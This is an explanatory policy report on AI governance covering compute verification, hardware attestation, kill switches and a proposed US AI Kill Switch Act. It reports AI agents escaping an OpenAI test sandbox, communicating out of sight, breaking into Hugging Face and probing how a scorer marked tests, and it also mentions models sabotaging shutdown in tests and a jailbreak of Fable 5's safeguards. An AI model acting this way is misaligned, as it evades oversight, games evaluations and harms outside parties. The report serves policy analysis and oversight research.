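Ződi and Bódig warn that governments short of money and expertise find technical solutions hard to resist, and may come to depend on the companies that supply them. They also say their view holds only as long as somebody bears responsibility for what the code does to people. That condition is fairly easy to meet for a hosted model, because its provider can be found, but much harder to meet for an open-weight model that strangers have copied and altered.

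## The view that law should require technical safeguards and rely on them

Supporters of a third position, which combines parts of the other two, want legislators to set the duty and the penalty, and engineers to supply the control and the evidence. Virginia's speed limiter programme already works this way, since a judge orders the device and the device limits the car's speed. The AI Kill Switch Act takes a similar approach to shutdowns, and Article 50 of the EU AI Act takes one to marking AI output.

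### Rules that nobody can check

A rule is weak if nobody can tell whether people obey it. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses a systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the model's developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examined this rule, a US reporting order that the government revoked in January 2025, and Britain's voluntary testing of new models. All three relied on companies to report their own computing figures, and none had an independent technical means of checking them. A company that went slightly over the EU threshold could report a figure slightly under it, and the regulator would have trouble proving that figure false.

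Technical evidence makes a rule much easier to enforce within one country, but authorities can often manage without it because investigators can demand documents, question staff and listen to whistleblowers.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) adopts a version of this position. *Trust but Verify* (GovAI, 2026; first published by the Carnegie Endowment) describes a division of labour in which companies design their own ways of managing risk, because they hold much of the technical expertise, and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies can then verify the companies' claims.

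### Agreements between states

The argument is much stronger for agreements between countries. An American regulator cannot search a Chinese laboratory, and no court can compel both governments to keep a promise. If the two governments agreed not to train models above a certain size, each might prefer that both keep the agreement rather than both break it, but each would fear being the only one to keep it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

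Cooperation can survive if the parties expect to keep dealing with each other, can detect cheating and can punish it, according to Harack, Trager and colleagues in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report. Verification provides the detection, but punishment has to come from somewhere else. Verification also lets a state prove that it is keeping its word, which may matter just as much to a nervous rival.

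The history of arms control mostly supports them. States agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after they had spent decades solving the problem of verification. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Governments will therefore sometimes accept a rule they cannot check, but probably not if they think a rival's cheating could decide a war.

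Even good verification is only part of an agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists the components as the rules, an institution that enforces them and settles disputes, and the technical mechanisms. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) likewise says that its mechanisms can detect violations but cannot enforce compliance on their own. Some of these mechanisms are quite ordinary, such as a video tour of a data centre in which an auditor tells the person holding the camera where to go. The paper suggests using export controls to try out methods that a wider treaty might need later.

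The United States and China are still far from such a treaty. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that they held talks on AI in September 2026, even as President Trump publicly rejected guardrails. The two governments proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Such a system depends on honesty, because neither government can easily tell whether the other has concealed an incident. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks.

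### Proving that something did not happen

A state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one, or that no secret team is training a forbidden model, is much harder. Harack and colleagues describe three ways inspectors cope with this difficulty.

Inspectors usually begin with what a state declares, such as a list of its data centres, because they can check a specific claim. They also look for omissions, using satellite images or intelligence. Finally, they can track scarce goods such as AI chips. If a country has 100,000 chips and inspectors can account for the work of 95,000, a hidden project has at most 5,000. The calculation fails if the country also makes chips in secret, although secret production would take money and skilled people away from its known factories.

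Inspectors must also find out what the chips did without learning military or commercial secrets. For this, Harack and colleagues propose a shared data centre that both states build and guard, and where neither can read the other's data:

1. Equipment in the inspected state's own data centres produces cryptographic commitments to the data in each computation, including the code and the model's weights.
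2. The state later submits the data to the shared data centre, where the commitments show that it has not swapped the data for something more innocent.
3. Software in the shared data centre tests whether the computation broke the rules.
4. The inspectors receive the result of the test but not the data.

The commitments could come from security features inside AI chips or from separate devices on the network. New chip features would take years to spread, and a rival cannot fully inspect a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Separate devices could use older and simpler chips, which the two states might even manufacture together, and a focused effort might produce them in months. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes using such devices to collect evidence at the link between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors would still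 have to work out from this raw evidence whether the state complied.

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources, but not one that regulates computation in data centres. They think the second kind could become verifiable with five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about AI-enabled weapons, because these move around and armies do not want outsiders to examine them. Their forecast for data centres deliberately assumes difficult conditions, such as rapid progress in algorithms, but it also depends on political will and on a shared data centre that still needs much research.

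### What legislators could require now

A government writing a domestic law has more mechanisms to choose from. Ansari's September 2026 study, *Beyond Training*, uses a four-point scale to rate the readiness of six mechanisms for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement.

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially | Fifteen, including account identification, output filters, rate limits and off-switches |
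| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two or three years of further work | Hardware attestation of a model's answers; logs that classify the work a model is doing |
| Requires research and development | Key parts are missing, and may take five to ten years | Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers; hardware-backed certificates for each answer |
| Speculative | Only an academic concept exists | Monitoring the energy and cost of each request |

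The top rating means only that the underlying technology is in production, not that a regulator could rely on it. For example, reports of a model's test results count as deployable, although no provider in the study signs them cryptographically and a dishonest company could misreport a score. Ansari gathered the evidence by searching the documentation of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI by keyword, without reading it in full.

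Ansari then considered which adversaries each mechanism could withstand: a model's developer, the organisation running it (the deployer), a user, or someone who retrains it, each at three levels of capability. Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms were adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user, and three against a highly capable one.

Seventeen of the mechanisms were inadequate against a highly capable state running the model itself, because a commercial provider's account checks and filters have no effect on the state's own machines. The other three offered only partial protection. Two of these, hardware attestation and cryptographic signatures on an AI agent's use of tools, do a little better because they are hard to forge, but a state might compromise the system that issues them. The third is rate limits, and its partial rating looks generous, since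 a state with enough of its own machines does not have to accept anyone's quota. No second rater checked this part of the study, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact counts.

Some of the ratings also support the case for a public authority. An attestation is useful only if someone trustworthy verifies it. Ansari therefore rated attestation, zero-knowledge proofs and certificates for each answer as structurally blocked under industry self-regulation, where the companies that need checking also set the standards. This result follows partly from Ansari's definition of self-regulation, which excludes industry schemes with accredited laboratories or independent auditors. Such a scheme might provide trustworthy verification without a statute, at least for companies willing to join.

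### The "substitution principle"

*Beyond Training* also sets out a "conditional substitution principle", which compares technical mechanisms with one another rather than with law. A government could, for instance, require cloud companies to identify customers who rent chips to train models, or require model providers to identify customers who send requests to finished models. Ansari pairs nine of the twenty mechanisms with a hardware counterpart in this way.

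According to the principle, either control in a pair gives comparable coverage if two conditions hold. The activity that the government wants to regulate must happen mainly at the stage where the control applies, and there must be a limit on how far developers can make up for less computation in training by using more when the model runs. The second condition is increasingly doubtful, because a model can often solve harder problems if its operator lets it reason for longer. If that condition fails, a control on training alone would miss some powerful systems.

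The principle can help a regulator choose between two controls, but it presupposes a regulator who can require one of them. It gives no reason to think that a company would adopt either control without a legal duty to do so.

### Attestation as a policy tool

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which Ansari published in April 2026, applies a similar readiness scale to twenty mechanisms in chips, data centres and supply chains. Attestation shows most clearly how law and hardware could work together. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has secret keys built in at the factory, accepts only signed firmware when it starts, and can issue a signed report that an outside party can check. In principle, a statute could require a developer to prove that it ran a particular safety test, or that it left a prohibited dataset out of training, without showing anyone the model.

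Chips cannot yet support such an ambitious statute. The versions that Ansari reviewed could attest to work done on a single chip, but leading models train on hundreds or thousands at once. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support several chips together. In addition, the designers were trying to protect cloud customers from each other, whereas a regulator has to worry about the chip's owner, who can take it to a laboratory.

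Ansari responds by asking for less than perfect security. Signed firmware and similar measures should stop most companies that only want to avoid a fee or a reporting duty. A well-funded criminal group might attack the hardware physically, so the aim is to make cheating cost more than compliance. A state could defeat individual chips but would struggle to defeat thousands, and the greater danger is that it corrupts the design or manufacture of a whole production run. Against states, Ansari wants tamper-evident hardware, so that an attack leaves traces for inspectors to find, as in the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). George Shultz, the US secretary of state, defended a missile treaty on similar grounds in 1988, saying that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification."

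But a trace is useful only if inspectors look for it and somebody acts on what they find. The hardware a treaty would most need is the least mature. Counting operations on the chip, proving how a developer trained a model and building off-switches into chips all require more research. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the new chips would take another four years to spread. Governments can impose such features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and in Ansari's rough scenarios they lose that leverage between about 2032 and 2036.

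### The danger of freezing immature technology

People who distrust legislation object that a mandate can lock in whatever technology exists when the legislature votes. Hardware attestation relies on cryptography built into the chip, so if researchers break that cryptography, owners may have to replace the chip. Software raises a milder version of the problem. The four providers in *Beyond Training* filter harmful output in four different ways, and a rule that described one company's filter would not fit the others. Ansari estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year, so a fixed statutory threshold misses increasingly capable models.

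Ansari largely agrees with the objection, arguing that laws that depend on unfinished mechanisms create duties nobody can enforce and damage the regulator's credibility, so governments should pay for the research first. GovAI also accepts that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, but warns that delay may leave people exposed to serious risks.

Supporters of mandates can reply that a statute need only specify the result. A duty to show that a safeguard works can outlast any particular safeguard, and SB 53 leaves companies some freedom to choose how they meet its requirements. This reply is persuasive for software, which a company can change in a week. It is weaker for chips, because somebody has to settle on a design years before a treaty can use it. Flexible duties also have a drawback, because a company can satisfy a vague demand for evidence with poor evidence.

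### The need for competent and honest regulators

Critics on the other side worry about who would hold these powers. A registry of chips that helps officials enforce a treaty could also help them find and harass a university laboratory they disliked. Large AI companies might persuade a regulator to set requirements that only they can afford. Monitoring individual requests to a model would be more like surveilling private communications than inspecting a factory.

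The objection is most serious for mechanisms that let an authority disable chips remotely. A few chip-producing countries, above all the United States, could then switch off computers that other countries had paid for. By contrast, the IAEA works with the consent of its member states and cannot shut down a nuclear plant remotely. Some researchers propose requiring a majority of a chosen group of governments to approve any order to disable chips, but Ansari found no detailed design for this.

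Incompetence may be a more common problem than malice. A regulator with few engineers might accept an impressive certificate without asking what it proves. *Beyond Training* draws a lesson from aviation, where airlines, regulators and accident investigators belong to separate institutions so that nobody investigates their own mistakes. A country could organise AI oversight the same way, with courts to hear complaints, but the technology would then need even more law around it.

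Technology can reduce how much people must trust officials. In the shared data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, a corrupt inspector would never see valuable secrets and so could not steal them. But the inspector could still ignore a violation by a friendly company, or recommend a harsh penalty for a minor violation by its rival.

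## Whether a kill switch can stop every running copy

The large AI providers already have off-switches, which is why Ansari counted them among the controls that a government could require today. Each off-switch is a set of separate controls, so a provider can block a single answer or shut a model down for everyone.

### What a provider can halt

| Level | What happens | Who can do it | What carries on |
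|---|---|---|---|
| One request | A filter refuses the question or cuts off the answer | Developer, cloud host, or a business that adds its own filter | The user's other requests |
| One account | The provider slows, suspends or closes it | Developer or cloud host for direct customers; a business for its own users | Everyone else's access |
| One capability | The model stops handling a subject, or loses access to a tool | Developer; a business for the tools it has connected | The model's other uses |
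| One version | The provider retires it | Developer, with any cloud host that offers it | Other versions |
| The whole service | The provider stops answering requests | Developer or cloud host | Customers' own software, and the effects of work already done |

A block on one request may last only a moment, but if a customer keeps breaking the rules, Anthropic's usage policy lets its staff slow the account, then suspend it, then close it. Slowing an account is easy because providers already limit how fast customers can send requests. In Ansari's survey, Anthropic allowed 50 requests a minute in its first customer tier and 4,000 in its fourth.

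Halting one capability is less precise. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Automatic classifiers sent requests that touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Users still got an answer, but both a chemistry teacher and a would-be poisoner could lose access to the better model.

Providers normally retire a model version on a schedule. OpenAI, for example, emails its customers in advance and gives them time to move. An emergency may leave no time for that, and the damage then depends on how each customer built its system. If an insurer uses a hosted model to sort incoming claims, its own software will keep running after the shutdown, but every request to the model will return an error. Unread claims will pile up unless the insurer has arranged for another model or a person to take over.

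To withdraw a version everywhere, the developer may also have to make sure that every other company hosting it stops serving it. Google offers Anthropic's models on its cloud, and Amazon and Microsoft offer OpenAI's.

These controls can substitute for law when the threat is a user, because a provider can close a fraudster's account without a court order or the fraudster's consent. They offer much less protection against the provider, which controls the switch and may not want to use it.

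### From escalators to AI agents

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, thinks the phrase "kill switch" misleads lawmakers by suggesting a single red button. *The Law of Stop* compares AI agents with three older technologies that people had to learn to stop.

An escalator's emergency stop comes closest to the red button. Anyone can see the danger, anyone may press the button, and stopping is usually safe. But in February 2026, a man was trapped at the foot of an escalator at a station near Boston for more than twenty minutes while riders walked past, until an employee stopped it. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone pressed the button within about two minutes.

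A chemical plant is hard to stop safely. It holds materials under heat and pressure, and a sudden loss of power can cause a leak, so trained staff shut it down in a fixed order. AI agents can also be hard to stop safely. If an agent is halfway through moving a company's customer records to a new database, an abrupt halt may leave some records in neither database.

On a railway, stopping one train affects the trains behind it. A passenger may notice a danger and pull the alarm, but the driver has to respond and the controllers have to manage the rest of the line.

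Perez argues that AI agents combine all these difficulties. A safe stop may have to follow a set order and involve several companies. The developer, the business using the agent and the owner of the servers can each halt only part of the work. Unlike a train, an agent may also act to get around the stop. In tests, some models have sabotaged attempts to shut them down, even when explicitly told to allow it. These tests were staged, so they do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

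Such resistance has limits, because a model only produces output, and an ordinary program carries out the actions specified in that output, such as sending an email. Revoking the program's password or cutting its connection therefore works whatever the model writes, as long as the agent cannot tamper with those controls. Agents can also be too obedient. Perez describes an agent that obeyed a stranger because he had copied its owner's display name. At his request it deleted its files, gave up its administrator rights and shut itself down.

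These comparisons suit some AI systems better than others. A chatbot that only answers questions is still much like an escalator, because its provider can stop it at once without leaving much unfinished.

### Where the switch does not reach

An agent's model and its program often run on different companies' servers. Perez lists six places where someone could intervene: the model, the program's connections to other services, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the electricity supply. Intervening at any one of them doesn't stop everything. If the developer stops the model, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If a business cuts off one service, the program may try another way to do the task. If a cloud company shuts down the program's server, someone can start the program again elsewhere. Cutting the power may destroy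 records that investigators need. None of these measures recalls messages the agent has already sent or reverses payments it has made.

Often nobody is watching while an agent works. The AI Agent Index (2025), which covered thirty agents, found that browser agents allowed only limited intervention mid-task, and that the agents businesses deployed often started in response to an event, with no person involved.

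Once somebody has copied the weights, the developer loses control of the model. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider how a government might shut down a dangerous AI system in an emergency. They think this is technically fairly simple if the system runs only in data centres, but they are unsure that anyone could do it if copies have spread to personal computers.

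The authorities would first have to find the copies. They might trace a system to a few data centres through its internet address, but it could also be running on a botnet, a scattered network of hijacked computers. As last resorts for further research, Barnett and colleagues mention shutting down parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, and spreading cyber weapons. Any of these could do enormous harm to people with no connection to the AI system.

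Barnett and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants governments to be able to halt AI development worldwide. Their doubts about shutdown deserve attention because they would like it to work. They put more hope in keeping dangerous weights from spreading. They think companies could guard weights better with significant effort, but that there is not yet a working prototype of a model that runs only on approved hardware. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call for an "Off Switch", by which they mean the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for a halt.

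### Six ways for a stop to fail

A switch can also fail when it reaches everything it needs to. Perez describes six scenarios, some of them imagined:

- A trading agent sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations.
- An agent lets a connected oven overheat, and the only person at home is a child with no account.
- An agent diverts electricity to its own computing and takes a country's desalination plants offline. Halting the agent does not bring the water back for days.
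- A system gets around the safeguard on a dangerous capability. The evidence that would justify a stop is scarce, and the system may resist.
- An ordinary assistant drifts beyond its task in small, reasonable steps, none of which seems to call for a halt.
- A pilot continues an unstable approach to a runway when the rules require another attempt. Only about 3 per cent of such approaches end in the required go-around.

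Better engineering could help with some of these. A broker could delay large trades, and an oven could have a button that works without an account. The desalination plants need a backup water supply more than a faster switch. The pilots already have a working control and clear instructions to use it, so their problem is judgement. Something similar happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

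OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate them from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, the company whose site hosts many open-weight models. Most of the dates come from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

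| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | After an alert, OpenAI's staff investigate unexpected activity by agents under test. On-call staff advise that there is no need to stop the run. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the affected internal service offline and revokes the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet. |
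| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 19–20 July | New alerts lead OpenAI to connect the intrusion with its own agents. It tells Hugging Face and begins containment. |
| 23 July | By this date, staff report that they have shut down all work involving the main model's family. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. |
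| 29 July | OpenAI has found one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family, and shuts it down. |

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the testing organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer marked their tests, some of which were impossible to pass honestly.

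Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials without knowing which model had carried out the attack. It had no kill switch to use because it had no access to that model. Its defences may not be the only reason the attack ended, because many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July and METR could not establish why.

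OpenAI, the only company that could switch the agents off, did not connect them to the intrusion until 20 July, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble, and the company accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response. Like the pilots, the staff on call in June had a working control and judged that they didn't need to use it. Their decision looks worse in hindsight than it probably did then. Even in early July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realize how much the agents were communicating.

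The final week of the timeline is the best evidence on whether a switch can reach every copy. OpenAI was searching its own systems and had every reason to be thorough, yet it found another checkpoint six days after its staff had reported the model family shut down. It could shut that checkpoint down without asking anyone's permission, whereas a company looking for stolen copies would have to search systems it doesn't control and get permission to shut the copies down.

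Shutting down the agents did not undo their work. OpenAI's staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model had already used what the earlier agents left behind to regain high-level access.

Outsiders have not confirmed OpenAI's account of the shutdown. METR's team spent six days at the company, but its assessment did not cover OpenAI's response or plans for improvement. The team had so many long records to study that it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Its figures for the attack are therefore approximate, although OpenAI did not pay the team for the assessment.

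OpenAI has since promised stronger isolation and closer monitoring. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### What a few large providers can and cannot control

Supporters of kill switches can reply that people mostly use the most capable models through a few providers. Switches at those companies would cover most use of these models, and an attacker who lost access would have to use a weaker one. The July incident partly supports this argument, since OpenAI shut down nearly all the relevant work within days of learning what its agents had done.

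Open-weight models weaken this reply but don't defeat it. The best of them are only months behind the best closed models, so a provider can control a new ability only until anyone can download a model that has nearly the same ability. After that, switching off the hosted model achieves much less. But those months give software companies time to repair flaws before attackers everywhere have the means to find them.

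Careful organisations also have good reason to want a model that nobody else can switch off. Hugging Face's investigators first sent their records of the attack to hosted models, but the requests were blocked by the providers' filters, which could not distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. The investigators then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, and did in hours what they say would usually take days. Hugging Face now advises other companies to have such a model ready before an attack.

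When Hugging Face gave that advice, it did not know whether its attacker was using a hosted model or an open-weight one. Fortunately, the model was hosted. If the agents had been running an open-weight model on a criminal's own computers, no provider could have done what OpenAI did in late July.

Cloud companies can stop some copies. The largest open-weight models need more computing power than most people own, so many users rent it from a company that can cut them off. The company must first identify which users to cut off, though. Ansari points out that customers who train large models are fairly easy to identify, because they book a lot of computing power for a long time. Requests to a finished model are small, numerous and often automated, so a harmful one is much harder to pick out. Cloud companies also cannot cut off an attacker who owns enough chips to run the model.

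## Who may order a shutdown, and on what evidence

A provider can shut down a model on its own servers whenever it chooses. The questions of whether a government may force a shutdown, and what it must show first, became pressing in June 2026, when US officials interrupted the release of Anthropic's two most capable models.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. The public got Fable 5, whose classifiers divert risky requests to a weaker model. A few trusted organisations got Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to defend computer systems.

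Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter that cited national security. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

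The letter is unpublished. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes it as an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so within hours it cut off everyone, including Americans, whom the order, by Anthropic's account, did not cover.

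*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) concludes that the department most likely relied on export controls, which would explain why the order depended on nationality. Under these rules, the department can send a company a letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Export law deals with what reaches foreigners, so it was a poor fit for this danger, because a bypass that helps a foreign hacker would help an American one just as much.

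Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the legal basis plausible but far from secure. Export controls best fit a model's weights, which customers of a hosted model never receive. The controls arguably cover dangerous instructions that a model writes, but it is much less clear that they cover using a model over the internet. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to such remote access. The government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

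### The disputed evidence

Rozenshtein relies on David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, for the government's side of the story. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, demonstrated a bypass that could make a cyber weapon work. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks says the officials then reluctantly turned to export controls because the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Amazon's reported role gives this account some weight, since Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, and so had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

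Anthropic replied on the day of the order that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read particular code and fix the flaws in it. The company said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It objected that if every developer had to recall a model over such a finding, new releases would more or less stop across the industry.

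When Anthropic later tested this, many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tried could also produce the one exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models.

The two sides may have been judging the same event by different standards. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. Someone who gets past the classifiers may therefore get help only with harmless requests in that margin. In that case, an official's report that the safeguards had failed and the company's report that nothing dangerous had got out could both be true.

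Outsiders cannot settle which description is fairer, because Anthropic ran the comparison itself and badly wanted its product back, and the government never disclosed a specific finding. The public evidence leans towards Anthropic. By the company's account, researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government also reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable abilities, which is hard to explain if the reason for the order was purely technical. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order.

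### What the shutdown settled

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also interrupts more harmless requests during routine coding. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, on 30 June it lifted the controls, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned worldwide.

The switch worked well technically. It stopped two models everywhere within hours, left Anthropic's other models running, and gave the company time to make a repair. But it could not separate users by nationality, the only distinction the order made. Officials and the company still had to spend almost three weeks working out whether a narrow bypass justified cutting off a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, and what Anthropic had to do to restore access.

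Perez uses the case to argue that stopping an AI system is an institutional practice, of which the switch is only a part. Somebody needs the technical means to interrupt the system, and somebody needs the authority to order it. The parties also need to know what evidence justifies an order and whose judgement of that evidence counts. In June, Anthropic had the technical means, but the other three requirements were in dispute.

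A government can sometimes stop a model without issuing an order. Perez notes that OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model in the same month because the government asked it to. OpenAI had no legal duty to comply and did so under protest; the government's leverage came from voluntary agreements. But a company that complies with an informal request has no decision to appeal.

Better evidence would narrow such disputes. Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of a bypass. It would score how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same work. An agreed scale would have given both sides specific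 measures to argue about in June. But the companies drafting it have a commercial interest in making it lenient, and someone would still have to decide how high a score justifies a shutdown.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is fair, clear and based on technical facts. Rozenshtein likewise thinks that if the government is going to switch models on and off, Congress has to set the standards.

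### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917 in the U.S. Congress, would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July.

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It binds a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. A company that only publishes weights for others to download would probably fall outside the bill too. The Secretary would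 have to update the definitions within 90 days and every year after that, so coverage could change a good deal without another vote in Congress.

A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider whether to require milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version, and whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Large providers can already do most of this, so the main effect would be to require what is now a commercial choice.

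The power to give orders would arise only once the Secretary determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
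- Its developer or operator loses control of it, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that they did not intend.

These thresholds are uneven. Ten deaths is a high bar, but the last definition, read literally, would cover an AI agent that pursues an unintended goal without hurting anybody. Preventing excessive shutdown orders in such cases would depend heavily on the requirement that an order be proportionate to the incident.

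An order would then run as follows:

1. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, determines that an incident has occurred, and orders the company to act.
2. The company carries out the order as soon as practicable. It preserves the model's weights and operating data, warns operators and users where it can, and confirms that it has complied.
3. The department checks the company's confirmation, for instance through an audit or an inspection, and the Secretary reports to Congress.
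4. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails.
5. The company has 60 days from the order to seek review in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia.

Breaking the Act's rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. For a company that barely met the revenue threshold, the larger sum would be nearly fifteen times its average daily revenue from the system.

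The rule that a petition does not suspend the order is harsh but sensible. If a company could keep a runaway system running by filing an objection, the power to order a shutdown would be nearly useless. But the rule also means that a company can lose days or weeks of business to a mistaken order, and the bill provides no compensation.

Neither of the summer's emergencies clearly qualifies. In June, a person got round Fable 5's safeguards, but as far as anyone has reported, the model itself did not resist, hide or cause serious damage, so none of the four kinds of incident occurred. The Secretary could therefore probably not have used this power to issue the June order.

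In July OpenAI's agents clearly did things that the company had not intended. But a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The department's lawyers could argue that the agents left the test when they broke into Hugging Face, though this might not persuade a court. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), a news story on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presented the bill as a response to the breach. However, the sponsors' copy of the text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, which may explain why the bill fits the breach poorly.

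The bill would also give companies 15 days to report an incident, longer than the roughly three days that OpenAI's agents spent attacking Hugging Face. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require disclosure within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but neither statute gives the authorities who receive those reports the power to stop the model.

### Arguments over a government switch

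The best reason for the bill is that a provider bears the cost of a shutdown, while outsiders may bear most of the harm if the system keeps running. ControlAI, a campaign group that endorses the bill, argues in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that a company that notices something badly wrong with a rival's system might need hours or days to reach and persuade the right people. It adds that a regulator with evidence of an emergency has no ready way to halt several companies at once.

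Experience with computer worms supports them. After the Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008, antivirus firms, internet registries and service providers formed a voluntary group to contain it. Members who disliked a request could leave, and Perez quotes a participant who recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

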